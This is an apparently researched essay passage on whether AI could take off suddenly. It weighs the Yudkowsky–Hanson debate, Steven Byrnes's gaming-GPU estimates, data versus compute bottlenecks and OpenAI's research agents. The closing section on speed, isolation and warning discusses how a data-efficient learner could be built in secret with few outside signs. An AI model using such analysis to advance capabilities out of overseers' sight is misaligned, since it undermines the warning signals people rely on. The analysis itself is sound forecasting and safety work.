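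*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored Yudkowsky's and Hanson's predictions and gave Hanson a slight lead. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, would fail. Hanson had thought it promising, since he agreed with its creator that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Hanson did better on the importance of computation. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 1996 might be able to run a mind about as smart as a human, while the biggest training runs now fill data centres. Some commenters dispute other parts of the scoring, especially on whether AI systems can easily exchange what they have learned.

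Yudkowsky found new support in 2021, when EfficientZero learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. In a published conversation with the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expected AI to progress gradually, Yudkowsky said that this result, if true, falsified Christiano's view. The result was a real jump in sample efficiency, but it didn't spread quickly to other kinds of learning, and five years later leading language models still train on trillions of tokens. A breakthrough in one domain may take a long time to carry over to others, or may never do so.

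### Byrnes and the gaming GPU

In June 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes revived the case for a sudden takeoff with an argument about the brain. He describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as roughly 100 million copies of a similar unit that together form a fairly uniform learning system. The design has to fit in the genome, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets, which they hadn't evolved to do. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models don't have it.

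He expects someone to find it eventually, and he makes several striking estimates about what would happen next:

| | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Hardware for human-level AI at human speed | About one consumer gaming GPU (graphics card), even for training from scratch |
| Computation for training | 1,000 times less than language models used in 2022 |
| Research between the first impressive results and superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
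| Time between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence | 0 to 2 years |

The research estimate depends on how such a system would learn. Language models become useful early because they imitate people. Byrnes's system would have to build its understanding from scratch, much as AlphaZero did with chess. Nobody would pay it much attention until it was nearly as capable as a person, and by then most of the hard work would be done. Its developers could make it bigger, run it faster or copy it, so it would soon pass human level without having to redesign itself first.

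The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that the method is easy to find. The genome can hold 750 megabytes, which is small for a trained network but very large for a learning algorithm. Byrnes notes that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. One critic of his post expects the brain to turn out messier than he thinks. Another notes that several newer network designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, and suspects that they all share a bottleneck that only scale removes.

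Byrnes's hardware estimate looks too low. One commenter estimated that a brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. A gaming GPU that performs 10^14 operations a second would need about 95 years to do that many. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of the largest gaming cards. Byrnes could be right if a program can do what the brain does with much less computation and memory, but nobody has shown that it can.

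His broader conclusion still holds with a much higher estimate. The commenter thought 3 × 10^23 operations cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost perhaps $30,000 by 2030. Thousands of companies and universities could afford that.

The comparison with AlphaZero is a bigger problem for his argument. AlphaZero could keep improving past human level because the rules of chess determined exactly who had won, however strong it became. Outside games, a learner that has caught up with people must discover things nobody yet knows, and there is no perfect simulator of medicine or politics to check its answers against.

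Byrnes challenges people who expect a slow takeoff to name something that would hold such a system back even after hundreds of person-years of work. One answer is that it would have to wait for real-world results. Byrnes defines superintelligence as the ability to work things out quickly, rather than already knowing them. His example is an AI that has never heard of cryptocurrency and becomes a leading expert after a day of reading. This only partly answers the objection, because the AI in his example can read what people have already written about cryptocurrency instead of waiting for new results.

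Byrnes also had to explain why nobody had found such a powerful method already. He pointed out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that the Riemann hypothesis remained unproved despite a million-dollar prize. Seventeen months later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge released the computer-checked proof described earlier, which he had found with Claude. The proof fits Byrnes's view that an important idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but it counts against his prediction that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like search engines.

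### Opposite conclusions from the same gap

The LessWrong post from 2026 discussed earlier disputes Byrnes's expectation that a more efficient learner would need little computation. It argues that most ways to save data, such as practising inside a world model, using a larger network or searching longer before acting, require more computation. If so, a project short of data would need more hardware than today's developers use, which would make it harder to hide in a basement.

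Many of the results in earlier sections fit this trade-off between data and computation. EfficientZero V2 re-examines old experience, and Kim and colleagues' best results came from training several models instead of one. But KataGo needed far less self-play and far less computation than an earlier copy of AlphaZero. Transformers also learned more than LSTMs from the same amount of computation, and the advantage grew with scale. The brain learns from little text and runs on about 20 watts. So the trade-off describes current methods, and a better algorithm could reduce the need for both data and computation.

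Yarrow Bouchard draws a very different conclusion from the gap. In October 2025, Bouchard put the chance of general AI within seven years at well under 0.1%, arguing that general AI must learn from new examples at least as efficiently as people do and that nobody knows how to build such a system. Even if someone discovered the right approach soon, Bouchard thought turning it into a working system would take more than seven years.

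Byrnes agrees that today's methods lack something fundamental, but says this does not justify such confidence. In 2018 few people had heard of large language models, and by 2025 these models could solve problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Bouchard replied that those seven years had still not produced general AI, which is true but not enough to support the estimate. Without knowing what the missing idea is, nobody can say with 99.9% confidence that it will take longer than seven years to find and develop.

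Bouchard's standard may also be too strict. One reader objected that AI could automate human work even with lower data efficiency, because it is cheap and fast enough to compensate. Bouchard had mentioned original scientific discovery as a test that language models had never passed. In 2026 they helped settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, though they still needed as much training data as before. Inefficient learners can therefore become superhuman in at least some intellectual fields, which weakens both Bouchard's case and Byrnes's claim that only a new kind of learner could go that far.

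### What an isolated project would be short of

Much of the data a project would need already exists, whereas step 2 of the objection assumes that the project would have to gather it. At about four bytes per token, the text Meta used to train Llama 3.1 would take up roughly 62 terabytes. That fits on a few large hard drives, so a group with no internet connection could keep a copy.

Such a group would run out of computation long before it ran out of text. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which would take one gaming GPU 12,000 years. With today's methods, an isolated project needs a data centre. A learner that needed much less text would change this. A 13-year-old has heard about 133 million tokens. If Llama 3.1 were trained over 90 days, it would process that many in 66 seconds. A learner that did 10,000 times as much computation on each token would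 take about eight days on the same hardware.

A project can also generate experience faster than a person accumulates it. AlphaStar's league played 13,300 years of game time in 44 days. Byrnes expects his system to reach adult human level in a couple of weeks, about 500 times as fast as a person grows up. It would need recordings, books and simulated worlds good enough to replace the experience of a childhood. The XLand agents learned to experiment in simulated worlds, but nobody has built one as varied as an ordinary life.

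Copying also helps, because a developer can duplicate a trained network at almost no cost, while every person has to learn to read separately. A thousand copies could each try something different and pool their experience for the next round of training. Directly combining what the copies have learned is harder. Developers can average the parameters of two image generators that started from the same network, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, but one commenter thinks nothing similar works for language models.

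None of this speeds up events in the outside world. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, however clever the researchers are. The same goes for learning how voters respond to a new law or whether a bridge lasts. Researchers can run many trials at once, but if each trial depends on the results of the last, they still have to wait for those results.

How much this matters depends on how much of the work consists of waiting. Suppose a share w of a project's time goes on things that faster thinking can't shorten, and that everything else becomes 1,000 times as fast. Then

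overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/1,000)

| Share of time spent waiting | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 times |
| 2% | 48 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 50% | 2 times |

In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast, with access to computers but no new physical experiments, might make progress 50 times as fast. By this formula, his guess implies that researchers today spend only about 2% of their working time waiting. That could be about right for someone who tests ideas on small networks, but it is much too low for someone who trains the largest models or develops medicines.

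However, the shares aren't fixed, because faster thinkers would choose smaller experiments, plan them better and replace some with calculation. MIRI makes this point against Chollet, who argued that bottlenecks elsewhere would always stop a self-improving system. Clever people do find ways around some bottlenecks, but some questions have no shortcut.

So step 2 is weakest for AI research, mathematics and programming, where a project can get most of its feedback from its own computers. It is much stronger for medicine, engineering and anything that depends on how people behave. An isolated system might become superhuman in the first group long before it does in the second.

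### Whether data-hungry systems could invent a better learner

Computers supply most of the feedback in AI research, so today's inefficient systems might discover an efficient method themselves. The best figures on their progress come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

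An agent that completes half of the short tasks is still far from doing research alone. If a project consists of ten such tasks in a row, and the agent gets each one right 46% of the time, it will finish the project unaided about once in 2,400 attempts. This calculation is too pessimistic, because real agents can notice mistakes and try again. Their ability to work alone could still improve abruptly, as with other all-or-nothing tasks.

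People still have to step in often. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People also chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments than ever, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the company's computing power had also grown, and that OpenAI hadn't shown that more agent hours produced proportionally more science.

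The search for a data-efficient learner would suit agents well because the experiments can be small. Training a BabyLM model with 120 million parameters on ten passes through 100 million words takes about 10^18 operations, which a gaming GPU can do in less than three hours. The computation that trained Llama 3.1 would be enough for about 40 million such runs. A program can score each run by how well the model predicts text that wasn't in its training data, so the agents would need no new data and little human help.

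A good score might not mean much, because methods that win on small data sets often lose their advantage on large ones. The best BabyLM entries are also good at grammar but know little about the world, and a search that rewarded better predictions might produce another model like them. The researchers would need a test of general learning, such as picking up an unfamiliar game from its rules. They would also need the agents to propose new kinds of learner, whereas most automated experiments adjust an existing one.

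The mathematical proofs of 2026 make this more plausible than it was when Byrnes dismissed it. At least one depended on a construction experts hadn't thought of. An efficient learner would be harder to recognise than a proof, because no program can certify that a system is generally intelligent. But a large gain in sample efficiency would be easy to measure, even if nobody understood how the learner worked.

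If agents did find such a method, its effects could spread quickly, because developers already have the text, data centres and engineers to use it at once. They could also train a system using it on far more data than a child gets. Byrnes says it hardly matters for his purposes who makes the discovery, since he is concerned with what happens afterwards.

### Speed, isolation and warning

"Sudden" can mean that AI improves quickly, that one project makes the advance alone, or that outsiders don't expect it. Each of these can happen without the others, though people often assume they go together.

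| Case | Speed | Isolation | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Three days | No human games, but some of Google's own chips | AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol |
| Language models since 2018 | Years | Text from the whole web and work by hired experts | Public releases, though most forecasters still expected too little |
| AI agents that automate research at a large company | Unknown | Little outside data, but a very large data centre | Whatever the company publishes |
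| Byrnes's scenario | Two years at most | Possible for tens of thousands of groups | Almost none |

A need for data most directly limits how isolated an AI developer can be. A company that has to hire thousands of experts depends on other people, and its competitors can hire them too. This was Hanson's main point, and it describes the past decade well. Yudkowsky doubted that large groups have such an advantage over individuals, citing a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. But Kasparov had learned from the same books and recorded games as everyone else. His win shows that crowds can be bad at combining what they know, but it is little evidence about whether one player could do well without that shared knowledge.

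The need for data slows an AI's progress only when the data isn't already available. A company with a full archive of data and a new training method could quickly improve its AI in any subject where a computer can check the answers. Progress would slow when the AI needed results from laboratories or customers. For example, an AI could make years of progress in mathematics within weeks but still have to wait months to find out whether a drug it designed works.

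Training that needs large amounts of data also gives outsiders some warning, because it requires large data centres, contracts with data suppliers and a lot of money, all of which journalists and governments can notice. But much of that activity would look the same whether a company was making steady progress or had just found a much better method. Individual skills can also appear abruptly during training, and nobody has shown how to predict one without knowing what to look for.

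A data-efficient learner would remove most of these signs. The first evidence might be a small model, trained on only 100 million words, that could learn an unfamiliar board game from a page of rules. Someone could get that result on a single graphics card without telling anyone.
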